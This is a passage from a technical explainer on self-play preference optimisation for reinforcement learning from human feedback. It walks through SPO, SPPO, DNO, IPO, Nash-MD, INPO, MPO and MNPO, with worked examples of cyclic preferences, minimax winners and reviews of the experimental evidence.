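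For step 5, the paper suggests established methods such as PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), which roughly approximate the multiplicative-weights update. In an existing training system, only the reward calculation has to change.

A queue doesn't work when the policy responds to prompts, because a summary of one article cannot meaningfully compete with a summary of another. In the version for prompts, the policy therefore produces k ≥ 2 responses to the same prompt, and each response's reward is its average margin over the other k − 1:

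r(y_i) = (1/(k − 1)) · Σ M(y_i, y_j), summed over all j ≠ i

Suppose one of four responses beats the other three, which form a cycle among themselves. The winner receives a reward of 1, and each of the others receives −1/3. Rewards for the same prompt always sum to zero, because every win for one response is a loss for another.

Two samples are enough to give a reward that is correct on average, because the second response is a random draw from the current policy. Extra samples only reduce the noise. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that needing a second sample is a computational disadvantage compared with reward models.

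### The average and the best checkpoint

The theoretical algorithm returns an average over all the policies from training, but the practical one returns a single checkpoint, which Theorem 2.3 doesn't cover. In the 100-round run, the checkpoint that is hardest to beat comes from round 5. It picks a 20% of the time, b 66% and c 14%. Its strongest rival beats it 56.0% of the time, while the average policy loses to its own strongest rival 52.0% of the time. The remaining 95 rounds produce no better checkpoint, although the average improves.

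It may be unclear which checkpoint is best. The policy from round 42 beats the one from round 26 in 66% of comparisons, round 49 beats round 42 in 91%, and round 26 beats round 49 in 89%. The checkpoints themselves form a cycle, so the result of a validation test depends on the opponents. If a true reward exists, this problem disappears and choosing the best checkpoint is reasonable.

Returning the average is possible but inconvenient. The simplest way is to store many checkpoints, choose one at random and follow it for a whole trajectory. Switching between checkpoints at each step would not work, because if one policy always passes an obstacle on the left and another always passes it on the right, an agent that switches between them halfway might hit it. A single policy with the right average probabilities exists, but averaging the networks' weights doesn't generally produce it, so developers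 would have to train another network to imitate the mixture.

Sampling creates a further difficulty. In round 71 of the run, the probability of c is about one in five million. In the exact calculation, this probability recovers to 46% by round 90 because c beats a. A learner that relies on samples would probably never draw c at that stage, so it would never discover that c had become the best reply. The extension to single comparisons avoids this by giving every option a minimum probability. In practice, methods such as PPO and SAC can include an entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices and has a similar effect, but without the same guarantee.

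### Learning from one's own mistakes

Swamy and colleagues also argue for SPO based on where the training data come from. Suppose a car learns to drive by copying an expert who always stays in the middle of the lane. If the car drifts slightly to one side, its training data contain nothing about this situation, so it is likely to make a larger error next, and the errors compound. With a 1% chance of error at each step, a policy has a more than 99% chance of leaving the familiar path at least once in 500 steps.

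They argue that DPO has the same weakness, because it learns from a fixed set of responses rather than from the policy's own. Their example is a model that fills in two words in the sentence "The … orbits around the …", choosing from "earth", "sun" and "moon". The only comparison in the dataset prefers "moon, earth" to "moon, sun". For the first word, the model writes "moon" most of the time but "earth" with a small probability ε, for example because training was imperfect. For the second word, there are two candidate policies:

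- The first always writes "earth".
- The second writes "earth" after "moon" and "sun" after "earth".

Both policies write the preferred sentence with probability 1 − ε and never write the rejected one, so any loss that depends only on the probabilities of the sentences in the dataset, such as the DPO loss, has the same value for both. But when the first word is "earth", the first policy writes that the earth orbits around the earth, while the second writes a correct sentence. A judge that reads the policies' own output would detect the difference.

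The example proves that the loss cannot distinguish these two policies, but it doesn't show which one training would produce. If the language model has already learned some astronomy, training may well produce the second. A dataset that also compared sentences starting with "earth" would remove the ambiguity. The argument favours online training in general, not SPO in particular. PPO with a reward model also learns from the policy's own responses, and the researchers list it as equally resistant to compounding errors.

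Experiments support the advantage of online training, but not necessarily this explanation for it. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that online methods clearly outperformed offline ones. Policies trained offline were better at classifying which of two responses was preferred but worse at generating good responses. Neither poor coverage in the offline data, which is the cause in the sentence example, nor the quality of that data could convincingly account for the gap on its own.

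*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) reports a gap of 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate between online and offline DPO, which stayed roughly constant as dataset size changed. The paper favours a different explanation, that judging responses is simpler to learn than producing them. Online training can then fit a judge to limited data and use it to guide the policy. If so, the gap should vanish with unlimited data.

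### Repeating DPO or reward modelling

The weaknesses of DPO and reward models are greatest when developers collect comparisons only once. Swamy and colleagues concede that frequent rounds of DPO, each with new comparisons from the current policy, would probably reduce compounding errors.

The arithmetic of the Bradley–Terry fit explains why repeated fitting might also find a minimax winner on average, as mentioned earlier. If developers compare pairs of responses drawn from the current policy p, the condition for the best-fitting scores becomes

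Σ p(y') σ(r(y) − r(y')) = Σ p(y') P(y ≻ y'), where both sums run over y'

for every response y that the policy can give. The right-hand side is the win rate of y against the current policy, which is SPO's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The left-hand side increases with r(y), so the fitted scores rank the responses exactly as SPO does. In the first round of the worked example, the fitted scores are −0.42, 0.42 and 0, and SPO's rewards are −0.2, 0.2 and 0. The scores are about twice as large, which has nearly the same effect as doubling the step size. After the policy changes, a new fit ranks the responses by their win rates against the new policy, so the scores can follow the cycle.

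The match requires comparisons from the current policy, an accurate fit, and small updates. Each round must also start from the current policy. If DPO keeps the original reference policy throughout, its solution in each round depends only on the latest scores, so the updates don't accumulate as they do in SPO.

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places such online preference methods between offline DPO and full reinforcement learning, and notes that they are still limited by what the policy produces. SPO shares this limitation, but it needs no new fit when the policy changes, because a judge that compares any two responses can calculate the new win rates directly.

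## Self-play against a learned reward model: the original experiments

In theory, a reward model that developers keep refitting to the current policy ranks outputs much as SPO does. Swamy and colleagues tested SPO against such a model to find out whether learning one helps when comparisons are easy to get and the policy can train on them directly. All their tasks are simulated, and a short program compares the outputs in place of a human rater.

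### The baseline

The baseline reward model scores each step of a trajectory based on the current state and action, and adds up the scores. The researchers fitted it to comparisons of whole trajectories with the Bradley–Terry loss. They drew new comparisons throughout training from the replay buffer, which stores the policy's past attempts. In the robot tasks, they trained the reward model on 64 comparisons after every 256 policy updates. They also rescored the stored steps with the latest reward model, which worked better than keeping the old scores.

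SPO and the baseline used the same reinforcement learning algorithms (SAC for the robots and PPO for discrete choices) and networks of the same size. They differed mainly in the source of the reward, but also in a few other settings. In some tasks, for example, SPO had a smaller replay buffer so that it wouldn't learn from outdated win rates.

This baseline is stronger than the usual pipeline, in which developers fit the reward model only once. When Swamy and colleagues froze the reward model partway through training, performance consistently fell. But they left out several techniques that help reward models learn from fewer comparisons, such as combining several models or choosing the most informative pairs. The baseline is therefore a good test of how well an up-to-date reward model can perform, though it is a poor guide to how few comparisons such a model needs.

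### Two tests with cycles

The simplest test uses the three-group population described earlier, in which each group cares about only one pair of options. The exact minimax winner is known, and the researchers varied the group sizes to change it. They trained each method for 50 million steps and recorded how often it picked each option over the whole run.

SPO's average choice almost exactly matched the minimax winner for every set of group sizes. The reward-model policy ended up picking one option nearly all the time. With three equal groups, such a policy loses two thirds of its comparisons with the option that beats it.

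Measuring the average suits SPO because its guarantee covers only the average. The result confirms the theory but doesn't show how good a single checkpoint would be.

The baseline's failure is more informative, because frequent refitting could plausibly have found the minimax winner on average. To give the baseline a fair chance, Swamy and colleagues updated its reward model every 16 policy updates and made its entropy bonus 100 times as large as SPO's. With a smaller bonus or rarer updates, the policy settled too early on an arbitrary option, and with more frequent updates learning became unstable. Another set-up might still work. One possible obstacle is that once a policy nearly always picks one option, most new comparisons are between that option and itself, so the reward model learns little about what would beat it. SPO also has to sample the better option before learning from it, but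 the option's win rate is then correct immediately.

SPO achieved its accuracy by comparing every choice with a queue of 1,000 earlier ones, which makes 50 billion comparisons over 50 million steps. This is feasible only in a simulation, where a program can look up the results in a small table.

The second test uses Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a flat surface. The preferences depend only on where the robot finishes each attempt. An attempt loses to one that finishes up to 45 degrees ahead of it around the starting point, so the preferences form a cycle. This angle preference has a weight of 0.7. A preference for finishing farther from the starting point, up to a radius of 10, has the other 0.3. Without the distance preference, the robot had trouble controlling its angle, because a small movement near the starting point changes the angle a lot.

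Nobody can calculate the exact minimax winner for this task, but by symmetry it should finish in every direction equally often and stay away from the centre. In all ten runs, the robot swept out full circles over the course of training, with an average radius of about 10.

These circles match the ones the exact algorithm made with three options. A developer who kept one checkpoint would probably get a robot that favours one part of the circle, and a rival could aim just ahead of it. The paper reports no reward-model results for Ant, so the test shows that SPO can follow a cycle in a complicated task, but not that it does so better than the baseline.

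Anyone repeating the test will find that the appendix gives the queue length as 10 in one place and 100 in another, and that the published preference function breaks the rule that swapping two attempts must reverse the result. If both attempts finish beyond the radius of 10, the distance part favours whichever is listed first. This is probably harmless, since every attempt beyond that radius gets the same credit, but SPO's proof relies on the rule.

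### Tasks with a true reward

The next experiments use the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robot tasks with built-in rewards. The program always chose the trajectory with the higher total reward. These conditions should favour the baseline, because a score for each step explains the preferences. SPO still matched it on some tasks and learned faster on others.

SPO's reward depends only on how many recent attempts a new one beats, regardless of the margin. As the policy improves, so do the attempts in the queue, which makes the same reward harder to earn. A good reward model could give more detailed feedback by identifying which steps earned the reward, whereas SPO divides the reward equally among all steps. Either this detail was of little use in these tasks or the reward model didn't learn it well enough.

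Swamy and colleagues connect the result to their proof that SPO converges faster when one option is clearly best. The connection is loose because a neural network can represent far too many policies for the proof's bound to be meaningful.

In these experiments, SPO made about 1 million comparisons (10,000 attempts × a queue length of 100) and the baseline made about 2.5 million (roughly 39,000 reward-model updates × 64 comparisons each). The researchers did not choose their settings to reduce the number of comparisons, and they plotted performance against simulator steps, so the results don't show which method would do better with the same number of comparisons. Even a million comparisons would be too many for most projects with human raters, since they would take about 2,800 hours at ten seconds each.

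### Randomly flipped labels

To imitate disagreement between raters, Swamy and colleagues reversed each verdict with a fixed probability ε. On average, this shrinks every margin by the same factor:

E[noisy margin] = (1 − 2ε) · M(y, y')

The order of the trajectories stays the same, but individual rewards become less reliable. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a trajectory really beats 70 of the 100 in the queue. Its average reward falls from 0.40 to 0.24, and the flips add a random error with a standard deviation of 0.08. With a queue of ten, the standard deviation would be 0.25, larger than the average reward.

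SPO did about as well as the baseline on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. The researchers had expected it to be less robust, because a reward model learns from many comparisons at once, so errors in different directions partly cancel out, while SPO averages over only the comparisons in its queue. They conclude that a learned model helps little when raters are always right but can help a lot when they make mistakes.

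They suggest that a learned preference model might close the gap by averaging out some of the noise. Developers working with human ratings would probably need such a model anyway.

The noise gave every verdict the same chance of being wrong, whereas people disagree more about close calls than about obvious ones. The test shows that unreliable labels can make SPO perform worse, but not how much worse it would perform with real raters.

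### A cap on the last quarter

In the final test, the policy should earn as much reward as possible, but no more than a set amount, r_max, in the last quarter of the trajectory. A policy that earns at a steady rate can reach a total of at most 4 · r_max under this cap. To do better, it must earn faster in the first three quarters and then slow down. If r_max is 100, a policy that earns 200 in each of the first three quarters and 100 in the last reaches 700 instead of 400.

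SPO consistently passed the 4 · r_max mark, while the baseline often struggled to reach it. In both methods, the policy's only input is the current state, so it has to learn an unusually complicated rule for when to slow down. The baseline's reward model is a further handicap because it scores each step in isolation, giving the same action in the same state the same score at the start and end of a trajectory. SPO's judge evaluates the whole trajectory, so it can detect whether the trajectory broke the cap.

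The baseline failed because it built its score from separate steps, so this result isn't evidence against scores in general. A single score for the whole trajectory could express the preference by subtracting a large penalty from the total reward if the last quarter exceeds the cap. Reward models for language models usually read the complete response, so they don't have the baseline's limitation.

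### The claim of greater efficiency

In the paper's abstract, Swamy and colleagues claim that SPO learns "significantly more efficiently" than reward-model methods and remains robust to cyclic and noisy preferences. The three-option test supports the claim about cycles well. The efficiency claim holds for some of the tasks with a true reward, if efficiency means fewer simulator steps. The noise claim is too strong, because SPO did noticeably worse than the baseline on some of the noisy tasks.

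All five tests also rely on a judge that answers immediately and costs almost nothing. No person compared any trajectories. The paper describes how to use SPO with prompts, with a language model as judge, or with a preference model trained on a fixed dataset, but it tests none of these, so the experiments leave out the conditions under which most developers use RLHF. The query counts don't carry over to language models either, because the queue can't be used when each prompt needs its own comparisons.

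### Later comparisons on control tasks

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to an independent test of SPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*. They compared their own version of SPO, which they call SPPO (also the name of a different method for language models), with a new method, hedged policy iteration (HPI). Both methods aim for a minimax winner, but SPO gives every step of a trajectory the same reward, while HPI gives each step its own reward by comparing it with steps from recent trajectories.

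The original experiments used 13 simulated robot tasks in which an attempt can last 2,048 steps. Eleven were standard tasks with a true reward, and two had cyclic preferences. The table shows the number of tasks on which SPO or HPI-Clip, a version of HPI with a PPO-style update, clearly learned faster over ten runs. "No clear difference" means the 95% confidence intervals overlapped.

| Tasks | Source of preferences | HPI-Clip faster | SPO faster | No clear difference |
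|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 standard | Exact | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 11 standard | Learned model | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 cyclic | Exact | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 cyclic | Learned model | 2 | 0 | 0 |

On the standard tasks with exact preferences, the margin between two steps was the difference between their true rewards. HPI-Clip then amounts to PPO with the true reward at every step, and SPO to PPO with the same rewards averaged over the trajectory. The comparison therefore measures how much the averaging worsens performance. To check this, the researchers averaged over different numbers of steps, from one to the whole trajectory. In most tasks, averaging over more steps gave worse results.

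This is consistent with the original finding that splitting the reward equally speeds up learning, because Swamy and colleagues compared an equal split with a single reward at the end, which is even harder to learn from. HPI also needs more from its judge, who must compare isolated moments. A rater who can say which of two robots walked better may have no opinion about two such moments, and SPO was designed for raters who judge only the whole attempt.

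The cyclic tasks test SPO more rigorously than Ant did. In one, a robot arm should trace a circle with its fingertip. In the other, a walking robot should divide its time equally between being high, fast and stable. Every 200,000 steps, Colaço Carr and colleagues trained a new rival to beat the current policy, to estimate how far it was from the minimax winner. Both versions of HPI came closer than SPO. However, they trained the final HPI policies, but not SPO's, to imitate an average over the whole run. Since the average is what converges when preferences are cyclic, some of HPI's lead may come from this extra step.

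Their version of SPO also differs from the original in ways that could affect the results. It uses PPO instead of SAC, and on the standard tasks its feedback included the size of each win. The researchers also thought the original experiments used a learning rate ten times higher for SPO than for ordinary SAC. They tried a higher rate, found that it hurt performance, and kept PPO's default. But the original appendix lists a lower rate for SPO (0.00003) than for SAC (0.0003), and the researchers don't report trying a lower one.

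They also found that, with a queue of 100, every self-play method they tried could suddenly collapse on easy tasks, such as balancing a pendulum. The original paper doesn't mention this problem. Once recent attempts are nearly perfect, a new one can hardly beat them, so the reward no longer guides the policy. Adding 100 samples from the first policy to the comparisons solved this, because a good attempt could then always beat something. With this fix, however, the policy no longer trains only against recent versions of itself.

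The rows for learned models partly fill a gap in the original experiments. For each method, the researchers saved 500 trajectories from a run with exact preferences, drew 100,000 comparisons from them, and trained three preference models. They then trained the method again from scratch, using these models in place of the exact preferences. SPO can evidently run on a fixed dataset, but the conditions were favourable because the saved trajectories came from a run with exact preferences. Each method also learned from its own earlier data, so a better method may have had better preference models. The researchers ran PPO with learned reward models on the same tasks, but their counts of wins and losses compare SPO only with HPI, so the counts don't show whether self-play or a reward model makes better use of a fixed set of comparisons.

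Whole trajectories are also hard for people to compare. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) give the example of a self-driving car, where a rater might have to watch hours of driving before choosing. Their method trains a policy directly on comparisons of short segments, without a reward model, and the segments need not start from the same situation. It outperformed three other methods without reward models in most of their robot and language-model tests, and its lead grew with task length. But segments could be too short. Swamy and colleagues had similarly found that shorter clips helped their reward-model baseline in some tasks and hurt it in others.

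Assmus and colleagues did not include SPO in their comparison. Like the Bradley–Terry model, their method assumes that preferences depend on the difference between two scores, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences, which is SPO's main advantage.

Research of this kind still commonly generates comparisons from the true reward instead of collecting them from people. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, presents a preference-based method that learned more smoothly than SAC on six simulated robot tasks. Its experiments generated 256 new preference pairs from the true reward for every training step, or 256 million over a million steps.

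## Self-play losses for language models

SPO leaves the policy update to a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO, which takes effort to run stably on a large language model. Several later methods replace that algorithm with a loss that developers can minimise by ordinary gradient descent, much as DPO did for reward-based RLHF. Most of them start from the same update. Let w_t(y) be the win rate of response y against the current policy π_t. The next policy is

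π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η w_t(y)) / Z_t

This is the multiplicative-weights update with win rates in place of margins. Win rates vary half as much as margins, so η = 2 here moves the policy as far as η = 1 did in the earlier run on the three-option example.

Like Z in the closed-form solution of RLHF, the constant Z_t is a sum over every possible response y. Its terms are π_t(y) · exp(η w_t(y)). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2500 possible responses of 500 tokens, which is too many to sum exactly, and sampling gives only a rough estimate. When η is large, most of the sum can come from a few rare responses with high win rates, which a small sample will probably miss.

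### SPPO: a target for each response

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, replace the constant with a guess. They developed their method independently of SPO and call it SPPO to tell the two apart. Taking logarithms of the update gives

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η w_t(y) − log Z_t

SPPO sets log Z_t to η/2 and fits the policy by least squares, minimising the average of

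[ log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η (ŵ(y) − 1/2) ]²

where ŵ(y) is the win rate estimated from a few samples. A response that wins more than half of its comparisons should become more likely, and one that wins fewer should become less likely.

The guess is too low unless every response ties with the policy. A policy wins half of its comparisons with itself, so the average of η w_t(y) is η/2, and the logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents. The error is small when η is small. In the worked example, with a uniform policy and η = 2, SPPO's targets for a, b and c are 27.3%, 40.7% and 33.3%, which add up to 101.3%.

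For large η, the error can be huge. Wu and colleagues show that as the number of responses grows, log Z_t approaches η/2 if every preference is a coin flip and log((e^η − 1)/η) if the responses have a strict ranking. The second value is about 0.54η for η = 1 but almost η for η = 1,000. Wu and colleagues used η = 1,000 in their experiments and kept η/2, partly because intransitive preferences had motivated the method. With η = 1,000 in the worked example, the true constant would be about 599 instead of 500, and SPPO would aim to multiply the probability of b by e^100.

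Training can still work because the direction of each step matters more than the final target. At the start of a round the log-ratio is zero, so the gradient step raises or lowers each response's log-probability in proportion to η(ŵ(y) − 1/2). This is a policy-gradient step, the basic update in reinforcement learning, with the win rate as the reward and 1/2 as the baseline. If the responses are random samples from π_t, a different baseline gives the same gradient on average, so the wrong constant does little harm at first. The experiments used a small learning rate and kept the model from the first pass through each round's prompts. Under these conditions, η probably acts more as a scale for the gradient than as a true step size.

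However, SPPO selects its training responses from a larger random sample. For each prompt, the policy writes five responses, and a small preference model called PairRM compares every pair. SPPO trains only on the two responses with the highest and lowest average scores, which exaggerates the difference between them. With a strict ranking, the best of five gets an estimated win rate of 90% (four wins and a tie with itself), but on average it would beat only 83% of the policy's responses.

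As noted earlier, the winner's probability can fall under DPO as long as the loser's falls faster. SPPO addresses this weakness by giving each response its own target. For a single pair with a clear winner, the target log-ratios are η/2 for the winner and −η/2 for the loser. If both probabilities fall, the loss remains high even if the gap between the log-ratios is right.

Wu and colleagues prove that the average policy over T rounds approaches a minimax winner at a rate of 1/√T if each regression is exact and η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Their experiments use three rounds and a very large η, which is far from these conditions. At η = 1,000, the inequality in their proof gives a lower bound of less than 0.05% on the average policy's win rate against its strongest rival. The theorem motivates the loss but doesn't explain how well the trained models perform.

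### DNO: matching differences

Another way to deal with Z_t is to remove it. Subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another cancels the constant:

log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y')/π_t(y')) = η (w_t(y) − w_t(y'))

Let h(y, y') be the left-hand side. The REBEL method fits this equation by squared error. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, treats it as classification. It trains the policy so that σ(h/η) matches the target σ(w_t(y) − w_t(y')), as Tsai and colleagues explain.

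DNO's target depends on how often each response wins against the current policy, not on the preference between the two responses. In the worked example, 70% of raters prefer a to b, but against a uniform policy b wins 60% of the time and a wins 40%, so the target favours b with a probability of 55%. Later, when the policy picks b more often, a has the higher win rate and the target favours a. DNO can therefore cycle, as SPO can.

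This version of DNO needs a win rate for every response in training. Its practical form, DNO-Prct, replaces the win rates with ratings. In Tsai and colleagues' implementation, the policy writes five responses to each prompt, and a stronger "teacher" model supplies a sixth. An annotator model rates all six from 0 to 6 in a single query. A response rated at least 5 forms a pair with each response rated at least two points lower. The required gap is only one point when the policy's response beats the teacher's. Training then minimises the DPO loss on these pairs, with π_t as the reference policy.

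DNO's loss is close to the DPO loss when its target is close to 1, because the part that favours the second response almost vanishes, leaving only −log σ of the scaled log-ratio. The target is σ of the gap between the two responses' win rates. That gap can't exceed 1, so the target can't exceed σ(1), or about 73%. Rosset and colleagues therefore multiply the win rates by a constant c and adjust the KL coefficient to keep the ideal update the same. For a gap of 0.5, a target of 99% requires c to be about 9. A larger c weakens their guarantee for finite data, so they keep only pairs with a large gap.

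Tsai and colleagues identify several places where the practical form departs from the theory:

- A gap of two points on a rating scale is not a measured gap in win rates. Their runs used a DPO coefficient of 0.1, and they didn't test whether this satisfies the scaling argument.
- The annotator sometimes returned too few scores or mixed up their order. The teacher's response always came last in the query, so any position bias affected it systematically. The ratings also had no control for length.
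- The policy writes its responses once, at the start of a round, so they represent it less and less well as training continues. Five responses also cover only a small part of what it can write.
- The guarantee covers an even mixture of all the policies from training, but the procedure keeps one checkpoint.

Two more differences matter when preferences cycle. The annotator gives each response a single score, and a ranking by score can't contain a cycle. It rates the responses side by side, so its scores might still reflect how each one compares with the rest, but nothing ensures this. DNO-Prct also reuses up to 30% of the pairs from the previous round and 15% from the round before that, without rating them again. If preferences cycle, these old pairs can give the wrong signal, as in the worked example, where b is better than a against the first policy but worse against later ones. Tsai and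 colleagues did not test intransitive preferences or the averaged policy.

Under the exact DNO update, each new policy beats the one before it. This does not guarantee overall progress, because when preferences are non-transitive, the policies can cycle even though each one beats its predecessor.

### IPO: a fixed opponent

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses preference probabilities without a Bradley–Terry model. It maximises the policy's win rate against a fixed policy μ, with the usual KL penalty:

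E[w_μ(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

IPO's opponent never changes, so w_μ(y) is one number for each response and acts as a reward. The solution is π ∝ π_ref · exp(w_μ/β). IPO averages over the cycle before training begins, as in the earlier example of a perfect judge that rewards responses for their win rate against a fixed mix.

In the worked example, with μ and the reference policy both uniform, a, b and c have win rates of 40%, 60% and 50%. With β = 0.1, the trained policy picks them about 9%, 67% and 24% of the time, and a policy that always picks b beats it in 60% of comparisons. As β approaches zero, the trained policy approaches always picking b, which loses to a in 70% of comparisons.

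IPO does improve on DPO when every rater prefers one response to another. In that case, the Bradley–Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite gap between the two scores, so DPO drives the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever the value of β. IPO uses win rates, which are bounded, so the KL penalty still has an effect. With two responses, a uniform reference and β = 1, IPO gives the rejected response a probability of 38%.

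Its loss needs only the winner y_w and the loser y_l of each comparison. It is the average of

[ h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β) ]²

where h now measures changes from π_ref. The loss seems to demand the same gap for every pair, however close the preference. But a close pair appears in the data in both orders, and the two demands partly cancel. If IPO could fit each pair separately, the best gap would be M(y, y')/(2β), which favours a over b in the worked example.

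The gaps can't vary separately, though, because each is the difference between two log-ratios. Least squares therefore has to compromise. If both responses in every pair come independently from μ, the compromise is exactly

h(y, y') = (w_μ(y) − w_μ(y')) / β

and it favours b over a. The formula depends on which policy supplied the pairs. If they come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset, the same loss measures win rates against an opponent that changes. Calandriello and colleagues, as Wu and colleagues report, showed in 2024 that repeated IPO training on self-generated data leads to a Nash equilibrium.

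### A game with a KL penalty

The guarantees for SPO, SPPO and DNO cover only the average policy, and the last one may circle away from the minimax winner, as it did in the run on the three-option example. A KL penalty can stop the circling. The payoff to the first player becomes

P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − β · KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref)

where P(π₁ ≻ π₂) is the first policy's win rate. Each player pays for moving away from the reference policy. The game has a single equilibrium, at which both players use the same policy. That policy must be the best reply to itself, so the closed-form solution from RLHF gives

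π ∝ π_ref · exp(w_π/β)

where w_π is the win rate against π itself. The cycle remains in the objective because the policy appears on both sides of the equation. But the penalty moves the equilibrium away from the minimax winner and towards the reference policy. The table shows the result for the worked example with a uniform reference.

| β | Equilibrium (a, b, c) | Strongest rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|
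| 1 | 31%, 37%, 32% | 60.1% |
| 0.1 | 34%, 47%, 19% | 52.7% |
| 0.01 | 41%, 42%, 17% | 50.2% |
| No penalty | 42%, 42%, 17% | 50.0% |

At β = 1, training barely moves the policy from the uniform reference, so the policy loses to b about as often as the reference does. No rival has a better penalised payoff at equilibrium, but a rival chosen without the penalty can still beat the policy more than half the time.

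Munos and colleagues (2023) approach this equilibrium with an algorithm called Nash-MD. In each round it forms a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies,

π_mix ∝ π_t^(1−ηβ) · π_ref^(ηβ)

and applies the multiplicative-weights update to the mixture, using win rates against it. The last policy converges, so developers don't need an average. Exact mixing would need another sum over all possible responses. For language models, Nash-MD mixes the probabilities of the next token instead, which requires a sum over only the vocabulary. This is an approximation, because mixing token by token doesn't give the same distribution as mixing complete responses.

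INPO (iterative Nash policy optimisation) uses almost the same update,

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^(1−ηβ) · π_ref^(ηβ) · exp(η w_t)

but its opponent is the current policy, not the mixture. To avoid the normalising constant, INPO compares pairs of responses from the current policy. It applies IPO's squared loss with a target of η/2 and measures h from the geometric mixture instead of π_ref. By the argument above, the fit then recovers differences in win rates from winners and losers alone, without estimating any win rate directly.

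The pull towards the reference is small in each round but enough to turn the outward spiral inward. Near the minimax winner of the worked example, the unpenalised update with η = 2 increases the distance to the winner by about 8% per round. With β = 0.1, the distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks by about 10% per round.

### Moving the penalty with the policy

A small β keeps the equilibrium close to the minimax winner but slows convergence. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, use a result in which each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1/(1 + ηβ), provided that η is no larger than a multiple of β. Under this guarantee, reducing β to a tenth can require a hundred times as many rounds.

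Their method, MPO, keeps a moderate penalty and updates the reference policy, which they call the magnet. Each stage trains the policy towards the equilibrium of the penalised game, and the resulting policy becomes the magnet for the next stage. Wang and colleagues prove that every stage brings the equilibrium closer to a minimax winner until it reaches one. In the worked example with β = 0.1 and a uniform first magnet, the strongest rival wins 52.7% of the time after the first stage, 51.4% after the second and 50.6% after the third.

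Developers can't easily tell when a language model has reached an equilibrium, so the practical version replaces the magnet after a set number of steps. A more serious change is that it also freezes the opponent between replacements, which saves memory because one extra model serves as both. The win rate against a frozen opponent is again a single score per response. If a stage runs to its optimum, the next policy is therefore

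π ∝ π_magnet · exp(w_magnet/β)

where w_magnet is the win rate against the frozen policy. This is the ordinary multiplicative-weights update with η = 1/β, and stopping a stage early only makes the step smaller. The proof requires an opponent that changes with the policy, so it doesn't cover the practical version. On the three-option example, the last policy of that version would circle just as SPO's does. The language-model experiments lasted only three or four rounds, which is probably too few for circling to matter.

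Wang and colleagues object to a fixed reference because the penalised equilibrium doesn't reflect people's true preferences. But the penalty also limits how far a policy can exploit errors in its judge. Each new magnet lets the policy move further from the original model, so MPO gradually loses this protection. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how reliably the judge evaluates unfamiliar text.

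Nash Mirror Prox, which Tiapkin and colleagues proposed in 2025, counters the circling by looking ahead. In each round, the algorithm takes a trial step, measures win rates against the resulting policy, then returns to the starting point and uses those win rates for the real step. The update therefore responds to the opponent's anticipated next policy. In the worked example, with η = 2 and no penalty, this kind of update would bring a policy near the minimax winner about 7% closer to it per round, while the ordinary update moves it 8% further away. Nash Mirror Prox adds look-ahead to the penalised game, so its last policy still approaches the shifted equilibrium, and each round needs two sets of comparisons.

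### More than one opponent

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO) extends the update to n players. Each player starts from the geometric mean of the other players' policies and favours responses with a high average win rate against them:

π_i ∝ (product of the other policies)^(1/(n−1)) · exp(η × average win rate)

If all players use the same policy, their geometric mean is that policy and the average win rate is the win rate against it, so the formula reduces to the two-player update. Extra players change the update only if their policies differ. In the time-dependent version, TD-MNPO, the extra players are earlier versions of the same model, each with its own weight.

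The MNPO paper uses this framework to describe several other methods as special cases. They differ mainly in the policy from which they measure log-ratios, the source of their pairs and the gap they aim for:

| Method | Log-ratios start from | Source of responses | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Reference policy | Fixed dataset | As large a gap as possible |
| IPO | Reference policy | Fixed dataset | A gap of 1/(2β) |
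| SPPO | Current policy | Current policy | η(ŵ − 1/2) for each response |
| DNO-Prct | Current policy | Current policy and a teacher | As large a gap as possible |
| INPO | Mixture of current and reference policies | Current policy | A gap of η/2 |
| TD-MNPO | Mixture of current and past policies | Current policy | A gap based on a reward model |

The past policies in TD-MNPO have less influence as opponents than the theory suggests. Like IPO and INPO, TD-MNPO uses a constant target, which here replaces the average win rate against all opponents. The paper claims that the two losses are equivalent when both responses come from the current policy. But by the argument given for IPO, such pairs measure win rates only against the current policy, so the past policies affect the update as starting points for the log-ratios rather than as opponents.

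They can still make training smoother. In the worked example with η = 2, giving the previous policy half the weight slows the outward spiral near the minimax winner from about 8% per round to about 1%. A fixed reference can reverse the spiral, but this weighting doesn't.

A second version, HT-MNPO, gives each player a different reward model, for example one for helpfulness and one for safety. One player's gain is then no longer another's loss, so the usual guarantee of convergence to an equilibrium doesn't apply. In the experiments, both versions got their preferences from reward models. A single reward model can't produce a preference cycle, so the results for TD-MNPO can't show that extra players help with cycles.

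### Searching for unfamiliar responses

The exact updates assume that we know the win rate of every response. A learner that relies on samples may never find the best reply to the current policy if that reply is very rare.

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that this can make INPO fail. They construct a game in which INPO, with n samples per round, stays far from the equilibrium through all T rounds with a probability of at least 1 − δ whenever

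4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · exp(1/(4β))

With β = 0.01 and δ = 1%, the condition holds for up to about 180 million samples in total. With β = 0.1, the exponential is only about 12, so the result rules out nothing of practical interest. The theorem describes a worst case with a small penalty, and ordinary prompts may be much easier.

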